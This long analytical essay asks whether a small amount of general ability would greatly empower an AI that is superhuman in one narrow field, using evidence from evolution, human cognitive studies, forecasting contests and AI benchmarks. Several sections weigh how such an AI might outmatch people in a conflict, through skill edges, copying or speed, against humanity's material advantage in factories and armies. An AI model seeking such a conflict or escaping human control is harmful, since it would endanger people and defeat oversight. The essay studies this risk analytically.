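| Product, with power = 100·g² | From 5 to 6 adds 1,100 to power, or 44% | From 50 to 51 adds 10,100, or 4% |
| Weak link, with N = 100 | From 0 to 5 adds 9.5, about 1.9 a unit | From 50 to 100 adds 33.3, about 0.7 a unit, and power never reaches 200 |
| Chain of ten steps | Raising each step from 0.5 to 0.6 adds half a percentage point | From 0.9 to 0.95 adds 25 points, and from 0.99 to 0.999 adds about 9 |
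| Independent routes, each with a 30% chance | The second route adds 21 points | The fifth adds 7 |

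## What evolution suggests about a little understanding and planning

The claim that a little general ability adds a great deal rests mainly on Wei Dai's question of why evolution had not filled human occupations with specialist species. If natural selection would have produced such species wherever they did better than a general mind with the same resources, their absence suggests that developing a general mind and then specialising is an effective way to become good at something.

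This assumes that natural selection has had enough time. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky calculated that a gene with a 3% reproductive advantage takes about 875 generations to spread through a population of 500,000. At 25 years a generation, that is about 22,000 years. Chemical engineering is less than 200 years old, so a species with an innate ability to do it could not have evolved by now, however good it would have been.

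Armstrong replied that most animal minds are extremely specialised, and he was right about older niches. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, mention birds with exceptional memories for food they have hidden, homing pigeons, and bees with complex communication systems.

But people have also moved into old niches that already had specialists. Polar bears evolved to catch seals on sea ice, and Inuit hunters caught the same seals at their breathing holes with harpoons. According to Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011), in *The cultural niche*, people left Africa 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, and reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000 years ago. Local genetic change played only a small part. The generalist's great advantage was that it could learn to live somewhere long before natural selection could have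 adapted a specialist to the place.

That advantage matters less for AI, because engineers can build a specialist directly. They can also use designs that evolution rarely finds, such as the freely rotating wheel. Yudkowsky gives the example of a chess program that ran at 2.8 billion operations a second and played far better than Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. A crude estimate for the human brain is 10¹⁶ operations a second, more than three million times as many. Although humans are good evidence that a generalist can specialise successfully, they give us little reason to expect a generalist to beat a purpose-built specialist.

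Armstrong's other reply was that human intelligence may have grown mainly through competition among humans. If so, the abilities that helped people outwit each other also made chemistry and programming possible, which suggests that those abilities were fairly broad. But such competition rewards being cleverer than rivals, however useful the extra cleverness is for other purposes. Brains might have kept growing for that reason alone, so their growth is an unreliable measure of how useful intelligence was for anything else.

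### What separates people from apes

Armstrong still conceded that a little understanding and planning can make a big difference. Humans are evidence of this only if understanding and planning account for much of the gap between humans and apes, and other factors could explain that gap.

The simplest difference between humans and other great apes is that humans have bigger brains. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* reports that humans have about 86 billion neurons, gorillas 33 billion and chimpanzees 28 billion. In the cortex, the brain's outer layer, *The elephant brain in numbers* reports about 8 billion neurons for chimpanzees, 9 billion for gorillas and orangutans, and only 5.6 billion for the African elephant. The human cortex has roughly twice as many neurons as the cortex of other great apes, according to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*.

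Apart from these numbers, the human brain is fairly ordinary. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that it follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains. *The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* cites the suggestion that superior human cognition may simply reflect the number of neurons. Yudkowsky doubts that size explains so much. He thinks that because strong selection can change an organ's size quickly, humans would have evolved much sooner if enlarging an early hominid's brain had been enough. He attributes most of the difference to better "algorithms", meaning ways of processing information.

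Herrmann and colleagues tested whether humans are better than apes at everything or only at some things. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a reward after its location changed. Others were social, such as working out what a person was trying to do. On the physical tasks the children and the chimpanzees were each right about 68% of the time, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks the children scored 74%, the chimpanzees 36% and the orangutans 33%.

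The widest gap was in learning by watching. After seeing someone solve a problem, the children solved it 86% of the time and the chimpanzees 10%. The chimpanzees were much better at using a stick to get a reward that was out of reach, succeeding 74% of the time compared with 23% for the children.

The researchers concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that the results did not support the idea that humans just have more general intelligence. This conclusion goes slightly beyond the results. The score for learning by watching comes from three trials per participant. The children also did better on three tasks that required judging physical causes. The researchers accept that the distinctive human ability may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, and such an ability would be quite general.

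The comparison also depends on age, since the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and the children had most of their development ahead of them. The physical tasks may also be too coarse to detect differences in general ability. *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery* used the same 16 tasks and found that macaques and baboons performed comparably to apes, although these monkeys have only 1 to 3 billion neurons in the cortex. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports a similar result for ravens. If monkeys can match chimpanzees on these tasks, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers doesn't show that their general abilities are equal.

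### Knowledge that no one person could invent

Boyd and colleagues think the average person is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning and reasoning about causes. They doubt this explains human success, because nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to survive in even one habitat. People depend on tools and practices that built up over generations, and often don't know why these work.

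Their best example is an expedition led by Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller. In 1846 the ice trapped his ships at King William Island in northern Canada. His expedition was the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration, with a large library and food for three years, but the whole crew died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet the Netsilik Inuit had lived on the island for almost a thousand years, and their name for its main harbour means "lots of fat". Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, who taught him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and he later completed the first voyage through the Northwest Passage.

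People can also lose knowledge without becoming less intelligent. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older, more knowledgeable members of the Polar Inuit of Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows, but could not make them. They went without these tools for about 40 years, and their numbers fell. Around 1862, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population grew again.

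These cases show that ordinary human intelligence can't quickly replace accumulated knowledge. They are much weaker evidence that intelligence matters little, because Amundsen learned in two winters what no ape could have learned from the same teachers. Yudkowsky considers the reverse case, in which someone transfers skills directly from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, and imagines the objection that chimpanzees would still probably never understand linear algebra, even in a million years. Learning ability and accumulated knowledge make each other more useful, so the gap between humans and apes does not measure the value of either alone.

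This weakens the claim about a little general ability less than it might seem, because general ability includes learning new fields, and the cultural explanation depends on humans being unusually good at that. Planning matters less in that explanation. Franklin's crew could plan, and had two years to do it, but lacked the local knowledge that a good plan required.

Human power came late, as Armstrong points out, because it took many people, over a long time, adding their understanding to what earlier generations had learned. Behaviourally modern people were living in Africa by 70,000 years ago, about 2,800 generations back, but industrial chemistry is only a dozen or so generations old. For most of that time, people with minds much like ours had no machines or cities. Human genes did change over this period. Yudkowsky cites a claim that the rate of genetic change rose a hundredfold after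 farming began, but he thinks much of this may have concerned things like digesting milk and wheat.

### An AI that learns from human text

A system that learns from human writing does not have to wait for this knowledge to build up. It can start with chemistry, accounting and a description of the stitches that make an Inuit boot waterproof. We can therefore infer little from the long delay in human history about how soon such a system could be powerful. A program that has learned only from chess games or molecular structures gains almost none of this knowledge. Two systems that are equally good at their specialties could therefore differ greatly in breadth because of what they learned from, and the one that learned from text may acquire a little breadth easily.

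Text leaves things out, though. The expedition's library did not save Franklin's crew, and the Polar Inuit knew what a kayak was but could not build one. People pass on some knowledge mainly by demonstration and correction. An AI might partly make up for this by asking people who know, as Amundsen did, but it would need to realise that something was missing and find someone willing to help. It might also know many facts without being able to weigh them against each other, as the planner had to in the Columbus example.

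Inherited knowledge would not give an AI the kind of lead that humans have over apes, either. Humans had accumulated culture and apes had almost none, but an AI's human opponents can read the same books it learned from. Any advantage it has in general knowledge would come from holding more of that knowledge than any one person does, or from sharing it faster.

Yudkowsky suggests that even if humans crossed a threshold when they learned to share knowledge, they might be only 1% of the way past it. AIs that could copy themselves and transfer complete skills would be much further along. He also considers the counterargument that going from no sharing to 1% might multiply a civilisation's results far more than going from 1% to 99%. On some assumptions, a thousand individuals who share 1% of what they know could outcompete a hundred million who share nothing, yet a thousand perfect sharers would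 lose to a hundred million who share 1%. As evidence against such diminishing returns, he cites the printing press, which seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had, long after people first learned to share knowledge.

### "A long way" and "a long way further"

Human success is evidence that a minimum of understanding and planning goes a long way, because apes have much less of both. It is little evidence for the stronger claim, which Armstrong kept separate, that a small increase beyond the human level would add much more. Even if the benefits of understanding and planning rise steeply up to the human level, they could follow any pattern above it.

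If a species takes off soon after it crosses some threshold of understanding, as suggested in the 2014 thread, humans could be only slightly above that threshold and still dominate the planet. This makes much better minds plausible, but it does not show how much more they could do.

Yudkowsky argues that evolution did not face sharply diminishing returns as it increased our ancestors' intelligence. In the fossil record, about 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, from *Homo erectus*, and 1.8 million years separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, he would expect the second period to have been longer. He accepts that selection for intelligence probably became stronger, which could make later progress look easier than it was. But a mutation with a 3% advantage has only about a 6% chance of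 spreading through a population, and smaller advantages are less likely to spread. If the benefit of each mutation had dropped very far, evolution would have nearly stopped.

His other argument starts from how much energy brains use. The human brain is about 2% of body weight but uses 20% of the body's energy at rest, according to Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*. If extra thinking had been worth little, brains should have shrunk as they became more efficient, because a smaller brain could have done the same thinking with less energy. Instead, hominid brains grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, so Yudkowsky infers that extra thinking remained worth the energy it used.

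Evolution is only indirect evidence of what intelligence can do, because it selects for offspring. Yudkowsky notes that John von Neumann had only one child. He also accepts that when everyone competes to mate with whoever seems cleverest, a tiny edge in intelligence can bring an outsized advantage in reproduction, which would not carry over to a machine working on a scientific problem. And he thinks the returns to intelligence may have levelled off in recent evolution, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, and human heads do not seem to be quite as large as childbirth allows.

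Several neuroscientists expect diminishing returns from making brains bigger. Larger brains need longer connections, which delay signals. Thicker nerve fibres carry signals faster, but doubling a fibre's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its signals by only about 40%. Simon Laughlin, who studies these limits at Cambridge, told Scientific American that he expects brains to become "less and less worthwhile the more you invest". This is evidence about how hard it is to get more intelligence out of nerve cells. Computers have different limits, and knowing the limits of either wouldn't tell us how much a somewhat smarter mind could achieve.

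The evolutionary record suggests that some general ability brings large benefits, but the evidence stops at human intelligence because no species has gone further. Yudkowsky replies that it would be strange if building better minds became much harder just above the human level, and that humans lack obvious advantages such as the ability to rewrite their own thinking. Both points are reasonable, but they are more about how easily better minds could exist than about how useful each improvement would be.

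We can also learn less from the evolutionary record about very small amounts of general ability than the phrase "a minimum" suggests, because apes are far from the bottom of the scale. They navigate, remember, use tools and keep track of rivals, and Yudkowsky describes human intelligence as icing on a cake that chimpanzees already have. Yet these abilities gave apes nothing like human power, which fits a threshold better than steadily diminishing returns. An AI with one great skill and much less breadth than an ape might gain almost nothing from a little more breadth, while one already close to human breadth, perhaps because it learned from human text, might gain a great deal.

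## Whether returns fall above the best human minds

The evolutionary record stops at human intelligence, but differences in general ability among people give some evidence about what more of it adds. The commenter who cited John von Neumann in the 2014 thread argued that general ability keeps helping up to his level, so it would be surprising if returns began to fall right above it. A fall starting there would need an explanation. On this view, a mind somewhat better than von Neumann's should gain a good deal from its extra ability.

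The argument assumes that returns hold up across the human range and that a fall just above it would be an unlikely coincidence. Even if both assumptions are true, they rule out only a sudden fall. Returns might decline so gradually that the human range is too short to reveal it. Suppose the weak-link model is right, narrow ability is 100, and the ablest person has a general ability of 100. Raising general ability from 95 to 100 adds 2.56 to power, and raising it from 100 to 105 adds 2.44. Nobody would notice that difference in data about people's careers. But raising it from 300 to 305 adds only 0.62.

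The human range may well be short in this sense. The essayist Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, cites the task of repeating a list of digits backwards, where people's limits range from three digits to seven. He also thinks such small differences help determine who becomes rich and who does important research. If he is right, the von Neumann argument is decent evidence about minds slightly above the best humans but poor evidence about minds far above them.

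### Ability and achievement

The most direct support for the first premise comes from a long-running study of mathematically precocious young people led by the psychologists David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow. In *Education, intelligence, placement, and selection*, Lubinski (2025) describes 12-year-olds who took the SAT, an American college entrance exam meant for people about five years older. Children who matched the average college-bound school-leaver could complete a high school course in three weeks, and those with scores in the top 5% could complete twice as much. The first group later earned doctorates at 10 times the usual rate and the second at 20 times. The higher scorers also produced more patents and publications.

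The learning rates are especially useful because they have real units. Psychologists set IQ scores by ranking people and fitting the ranks to a bell curve, so a straight line between IQ and some outcome might bend if we could measure ability itself. A rate such as three weeks per course doesn't depend on the bell curve, and by that measure the higher scorers learned twice as fast.

Lubinski also describes a 1928 study by Hollingworth and Cobb that followed two groups of children in the top 1% for IQ from age 8 to age 11. One group had IQs close to 145 and the other close to 165. The higher-IQ group learned noticeably more in reading, arithmetic and science, and the tests were too easy to show how much more. Among adults in the top 1%, the most able were more likely to produce creative work decades later, even when compared with people who had the same degrees from equally prestigious universities.

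Lubinski helped to lead the main study, and he wrote this article in praise of a book that defends testing, so he was not looking for reasons to doubt it. The children also qualified through tests of mathematical and verbal reasoning, so some of their later success may reflect narrow ability or early interest in those subjects rather than general ability.

Broader samples show a similar pattern with smaller effects. In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) used four studies that followed 48,558 people in the United States and Britain from 1957 onwards to test whether a curve described the link between ability and people's education, work, health and social lives better than a straight line did. On average, the straight line explained between almost none and about 26% of the differences between people, and a curve typically explained another 0.1%. The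 researchers found no level above which more ability stopped helping, and no sign that it did harm.

Research on job performance supports the same conclusion. *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* reports a meta-analysis that found curved relationships in only 5–6% of studies, about what chance would produce if each study used the usual 5% significance test.

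These samples contain few very able people, though. If scores follow a bell curve, about 490 of the 48,558 people were in the top 1%, and only about 65 had an IQ of 145 or more. Von Neumann's ability was far rarer than that. He is also only one case, the commenter picked him because he succeeded, and we don't know how many people with similar gifts achieved little. The evidence for steady returns is good up to roughly the top 1%, fair for some way above it, and close to anecdote at the highest levels, which matter most to the argument.

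### Ability and income

Income looks like an exception, at least in Sweden. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, compared 59,000 Swedish men's scores on a compulsory military test with their later pay. Average ability rose with pay up to about €60,000 a year. Above that it levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean, which about a sixth of people exceed. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them.

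The von Neumann argument depends on how well people do at each level of ability, whereas the Swedish study measured the average ability of men at each level of pay. The two can differ a great deal if luck matters. Oikofuge's blog post *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains this with a model by Denrell and Liu, in which early successes make later ones more likely. Extremely skilled people still do very well in the model, but lucky people of moderate skill are much more common, so they fill most of the places at the top.

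For example, suppose there are 100 extremely able people and 10,000 fairly able ones. An extremely able person has a 20% chance of ending up in the highest pay bracket and a 50% chance of ending up in the one below. For a fairly able person, the chances are 1% and 2%. The highest bracket then holds 20 extremely able people and 100 fairly able ones, and the bracket below holds 50 and 200. Extremely able people make up 17% of the highest bracket and 20% of the one below, even though they are 20 times as likely as fairly able people to reach the highest.

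The Swedish plateau may not be typical either. Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, ran the same analysis on Finnish conscripts and found no plateau. The relationship became steeper near the top, where 29% of the highest-paid 1% scored in the top band of the test. Men's average earnings at each level of ability, a more relevant measure for the argument, also rose all the way up. Terviö counted income from self-employment as well as wages, which might account for part of the difference from Sweden, but he called the reason a mystery.

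Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö later added Norway, with over 350,000 men from each country. Cowen (2024) quoted their summary in *IQ matters more at the very top*, a post on his blog, Marginal Revolution. The top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation above men on median pay, who scored half a standard deviation above the lowest-paid 1%. Some high-scoring men earned very little, but hardly any top earners had very low scores.

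Income can also exaggerate how much more the ablest people produce. If the best lawyer wins the case and the second best loses it, a tiny difference in ability may bring a large difference in pay but little more good legal work. Patents and discoveries are better evidence of what a more able mind could do, and they also seem to rise steeply with ability. Terviö cites research showing that about 7% of Finnish men with the top score on a test of visual reasoning became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median.

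### Brilliant people who fail outside their field

Another commenter in the 2014 thread replied that von Neumann might show there is no hard limit, but that there seem to be quite a lot of crazy chess grandmasters, mathematicians and composers. If great ability often comes with poor judgement elsewhere, a few people like von Neumann are weak evidence of what usually happens.

This is a fairly weak objection to steady returns. Eccentric geniuses are memorable, but the large samples show no general penalty for being clever. Many of the people the commenter had in mind also have an extraordinary gift for one thing, so they are evidence about narrow ability. They suggest that a person can be far ahead in one field without gaining much elsewhere.

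A statistical pattern also supports the reply. In the 1920s, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that scores on different mental tests correlate less strongly among very able people than among less able ones. Psychologists call this "Spearman's law of diminishing returns". If the loadings in the earlier example dropped to 0.6 and 0.5 in a more able group, the correlation between the two tests would fall from 0.56 to 0.30.

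The law means that g predicts less about how an able person will do on any particular test. Despite its name, it does not show that extra ability is worth less to the person who has it. The law does make the von Neumann argument harder to interpret, because his achievements might owe more to exceptional mathematical ability than to exceptional breadth. Cognitive tests also leave out much of what a plan needs. The Finnish army tests qualities such as self-confidence and leadership motivation as well, and these rose with earnings in much the same way as cognitive ability did. The two sets of scores correlated at only 0.41, so many clever men lacked the other qualities.

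### Reasons for a ceiling

The second premise assumes that von Neumann's level is an arbitrary point on the scale, but it is not arbitrary for tasks that people designed for people. A good pupil can reach the maximum mark on a school exam, and employers design jobs that someone they can hire will be able to do. This design explains why such tasks would have a ceiling close to the best humans. Natural problems, such as how a protein folds, give no reason to expect one.

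Commenters in a later LessWrong discussion disagreed about whether natural selection made people smarter only until the drawbacks outweighed the benefits. The drawbacks of large brains do not apply to computers, and one commenter argued that the wide variation in IQ within a population suggests selection for high IQ was never very strong.

Other explanations appeal to the tasks themselves, some of which have a best possible answer. In the travelling salesman problem, for example, the aim is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. By 2007, according to Gwern, researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible one. No system, however intelligent, could shorten that route by more than about 0.05%.

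How much a limit on performance matters depends on how close people already are to it. Chess has a best move in each position, but strong programs showed that grandmasters were further from perfect play than people might have supposed. Gwern quotes an estimate that even top grandmasters usually do well to choose the same move as a strong program 55% of the time. By another estimate he cites, professional Go players give away about 1.2% of their chance of winning with every move.

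Some work also depends on physical processes that take time. If a project is half thinking and half waiting for cells to grow or patients to respond, infinitely fast thinking would only halve its length. If waiting takes up 10% of the time, the project could go at most ten times as fast. Better thinking can also reduce the waiting, by choosing experiments that answer more questions at once or by running them in parallel, but it cannot shorten a five-year follow-up.

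### Limits to prediction

A more general argument for a ceiling starts from unpredictability. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* attributes a version of it to Anderson and Lawrence. As a mind looks further ahead, the number of possibilities grows exponentially and errors in its information accumulate. Past some point, a little more foresight would take exponentially more effort, so extra intelligence would have limited benefit.

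Weather forecasting shows how sharply returns can diminish. Forecasters have few measurements compared with the number of ways the atmosphere can vary. If the error in a forecast doubled every two days, measurements twice as accurate would extend a useful forecast by two days, and measurements a thousand times as accurate would extend it by about 20. A better mind could use the same measurements more skilfully, but its forecast errors would still double every two days.

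Sotala accepts that these limits exist but replies that humans needn't be anywhere near them, and he expects that AI could still improve substantially on human intelligence. An agent can also sometimes control an outcome instead of predicting it. Gwern quotes a remark attributed to von Neumann, that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. For example, someone who wants to prevent a flood can build a dam instead of forecasting the rain.

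A related argument comes from computational complexity. For many problems, the computing power needed for an exact solution grows steeply with the size of the problem, so a much more intelligent agent could solve only slightly larger ones. The writer Ramez Naam applied this to AIs that design their successors. He argued that if the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design one only about 1.4 times as intelligent as they are, or about 70% as intelligent as itself.

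Gwern objects that the AI could copy itself and get 100%. He also disputes the general argument. The theorems usually concern exact answers in the worst case, while a practical agent can accept a good approximation, as the travelling salesman researchers did. It can also use more computers or change the problem. For example, warehouse robots that navigate badly can follow barcodes on the floor.

His reply to the idea that diminishing returns would make AI harmless is also persuasive. A cat has about 11 times as many neurons as a mouse but does not seem 11 times as good at catching mice, so each added neuron probably helped less than the last on the way up to humans, yet people still came to dominate the planet. More computing power can have large consequences despite diminishing returns, depending on how large the remaining gains are in the situations where an agent uses them.

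### Forecasting as a test

Forecasting political and economic events is a good test for a ceiling on the returns to intelligence, because researchers can score forecasts against what happens. Some evidence suggests that the ceiling is low. Sotala's 2016 preprint describes a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which experienced experts forecast long-term political events no better than ordinary newspaper readers did. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein took this to mean that the task is impossible, because history depends on accidents. The twentieth century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female.

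Tetlock's later work shows that skill matters in shorter-term forecasting. In his Good Judgment Project, volunteers forecast events such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The best of them, whom he called superforecasters, had no special expertise on most of the questions but beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to classified data.

He used a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst possible, with 0.5 for guessing at random. In the first year the superforecasters scored 0.25 and the other volunteers 0.37, about the same as giving probabilities of 65% and 57%, respectively, to whatever happened. By the end of the second year the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which is like giving 81%, although part of that gain might come from easier questions. They also forecast events 300 days ahead as accurately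 as the other forecasters did events 100 days ahead.

Amateurs forecast better than intelligence analysts, who had presumably seemed close to the limit of accuracy. But the amateurs' success doesn't show how much more accurate than superforecasters a forecaster could be, or whether anyone can do well on the ten-year questions that Tetlock's experts did poorly on.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that few real tasks resemble chess, where human limitations let a machine pull far ahead. In forecasting, much of the remaining error cannot be removed by any amount of thinking. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools. They made a similar prediction about persuading people to act against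 their own interests.

In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that superforecasters still beat the best language models on ForecastBench, its ongoing forecasting test. The models had been improving steadily, and a straight-line projection had them catching up around November 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that machines will not get far ahead of humans, so a tie would not refute them. If they are right, scores should flatten once models reach the level of the best human teams. If scores instead kept improving at the same pace, that would be strong evidence against a ceiling there. The straight-line projection cannot tell us which will happen, because it assumes there is no ceiling.

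### Small advantages in contests

Even if better thinking improves each decision only slightly, it may be worth a lot against an opponent. In the Elo system for rating chess players, someone rated 400 points above an opponent should be ten times as likely to win, according to Chance's *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*. For a rating difference of d points, ignoring draws, the chance of winning a game is:

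$$P=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A lead of 100 Elo points gives a 64% chance of winning one game, about a 78% chance of winning a seven-game match and about a 91% chance over 21 games. Gwern does the same calculation for Magnus Carlsen, whose peak rating was 2,882, and the chess program Komodo, which was rated 3,358 in 2016. Komodo would win about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches.

Chess programs also show how returns can diminish without disappearing. In a 2013 test listed on the Chess Programming Wiki, the program Houdini 3 played against copies of itself that had half as much time to think. At the fastest speed, doubling the time added 144 Elo points. After seven more doublings, it added 51. By the Elo formula, the first doubling gives about a 70% chance of winning and the last about 57%. The last doubling takes far more computing and adds much less, but it would still be a useful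 advantage over a long match.

Advantages can also multiply across the stages of a project, as in Kremer's model. Someone who is 10% better at each of seven stages would produce nearly twice as much.

These examples favour the abler side in ways that real conflicts may not. Chess players start with equal forces and the same rules, and a long match gives luck time to even out. In a single game, the player with a 100-point lead still loses more than a third of the time. A large enough material advantage can also make up for an enormous gap in skill. An amateur rated about 1,100 played the program Stockfish, which started each game a rook down. The amateur needed about 20 games to get a draw and another 30 to get a win, when the odds of winning a normal game were perhaps one in a million. People would begin a conflict with an AI with a larger material advantage than a rook, since they hold nearly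 all the world's factories and armies.

### More minds and faster minds

An AI could do far more than von Neumann did without being much better at thinking. Sotala recounts Nick Bostrom's distinction between three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence thinks faster than people, a collective one consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence is vastly smarter than people. The von Neumann argument mainly concerns quality, and returns to quality could fall sharply above the human level while returns to speed and numbers stayed high.

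The biggest difference between machines and people is that machines can be copied. Gwern points out that producing a world-champion Go player takes millions of children to choose from and more than 15 years of training, while the Go program AlphaZero can simply be copied to another computer. Commenters on LessWrong have imagined a civilisation of billions of copies of John von Neumann. One said that identical copies would not be very useful until they had retrained in different subjects, because human groups gain much of their power from specialising. Another replied that the copies could divide up the subjects, so that if they needed a chemical factory, one could spend a few months learning chemical engineering while another learned accounting.

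The second commenter seems right that retraining would be a delay rather than a limit. But copies cannot solve every kind of problem. Garry Kasparov once beat a "world team" of thousands of players who voted on their moves, and adding more players of the same standard would probably not have helped much. Adding people or copies helps most when a problem splits into parts, or when someone can recognise a good answer after many have looked for one.

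### The first units and the last

The von Neumann argument concerns general ability at the top of the scale, whereas Armstrong's conclusion concerns the first breadth gained by a system that already has one overwhelming skill. Returns can be high at the bottom of the scale and low at the top, as they are in the weak-link model, so low returns at the top would not cast doubt on the value of a little breadth.

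The evidence about human ability does not cover the bottom of the scale either. People with low test scores still speak a language, learn jobs and organize a day's tasks. Even the least able people in these studies had far more breadth than a chess program. Studies that find no threshold among them show that more ability keeps helping people who already have the basics, but a threshold could still lie lower down.

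Whether returns fall above the best human minds affects how close a narrowly superhuman system could come to matching a broadly superhuman one. But narrow abilities have ceilings too, which makes a little breadth more valuable. A program that plans delivery routes within 0.05% of the shortest has almost nothing to gain from planning them better. Sending half the parcels by train could save far more, but the program would need to know something about trains to find this option.

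## Whether an AI can be far above people in one field and weak elsewhere

The studies of precocious children and high earners all concern people, whose abilities tend to be correlated. Armstrong's dangerous AI would have to be strong in some abilities and weak in others, and in *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* he said that this correlation need not exist for AIs.

### Programs that do one thing

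Many programs are far better than people in one field and weak elsewhere. DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go, but as the research organisation Epoch AI points out in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, it made no sense to ask it to do anything else. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins and other models learn the patterns in genomes, but neither kind could plan a meeting. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel write that the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

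Programs such as AlphaGo show that great skill in one field requires no skill in others, at least where the field has fixed rules or plenty of suitable data. They have no general ability, so they don't show that a system can combine one great skill with a little general ability. Adding a little would also be hard. AlphaGo, for example, learned from Go positions, and more of them wouldn't teach it about unrelated things such as budgets.

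A builder could instead connect the specialist to a language model, the way language models already use calculators and search engines. This evidently works when the specialist takes a clear request and returns a clear answer, though Armstrong doubted in 2014 that very different systems would connect usefully. Columbus's expedition also needed someone to judge how the answers affected each other.

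General systems have also overtaken specialised ones. Epoch AI notes that when language models were first becoming popular, models trained only to predict the next word of loosely filtered web text beat the leading specialised programs on many language tasks. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a more direct comparison. OpenAI tuned one of its general models for programming, gave it hand-written strategies for choosing which answers to submit, and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils. It scored near the middle of the contestants. OpenAI's later general model o3 reached the gold-medal standard on the same problems without hand-written strategies for the contest.

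The comparison is weaker evidence against Armstrong than it seems, because the contest system was also a general model with some extra training. A newer general model beat an older one that had been given help. Contest programming is also close to what language models learn anyway, since the web has so much code and so many explanations of it. Text contains far less about how a given protein folds, so a specialized AI with the right data should keep its lead in protein folding for longer.

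### Broad systems with gaps

Language models can do many kinds of task, but their strengths and weaknesses do not follow the human pattern. *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, by Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, collects examples. Models that answered about half of a set of PhD-level science questions correctly struggled to tell whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. When the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop, Claude chose the stock and set the prices, but it hesitated over an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 and sold metal cubes at a loss because it had not looked up what they cost.

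Those models are old, and anecdotes like these tend to overrepresent funny failures. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to cover the whole range of human mental abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of what mental tests measure, and made each worth up to 10 points.

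| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, meaning learning from recent experience and retaining it. That gap matters more to Armstrong's argument than the others, because learning new fields is half of what general ability means in this report. A model that can't retain what it learns from experience must rely on its training and whatever notes it has at hand.

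The scale stops at the level of a well-educated adult, which limits its use for judging lopsidedness. A model slightly better than such a person at mathematics gets the same 10 points as one better than any mathematician. Hendrycks and colleagues say that current AIs are far smarter than people on some specific tasks, but the scores don't measure how much smarter.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) criticises the total because it is an ordinary average, which lets an excellent score in one ability hide the complete lack of another. Multiplying the scores, as Armstrong did, would avoid this, but GPT-5's total would then be zero, the same as GPT-4's. Neither method seems right. GPT-5 is plainly more useful than GPT-4, and it can partly make up for its missing memory by reading notes. But being better at mathematics would not let it learn a job over several months as a new employee does.

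Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that there is any correct way to add such scores up. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and it becomes more general as the range of goals and environments widens. Nobody has a natural list of all goals and environments, or natural weights for them, so every total depends on arbitrary choices and another total would be just as reasonable. People usually choose tasks that people are good at, but a test could just as fairly include sonar, which dolphins use much better than humans.

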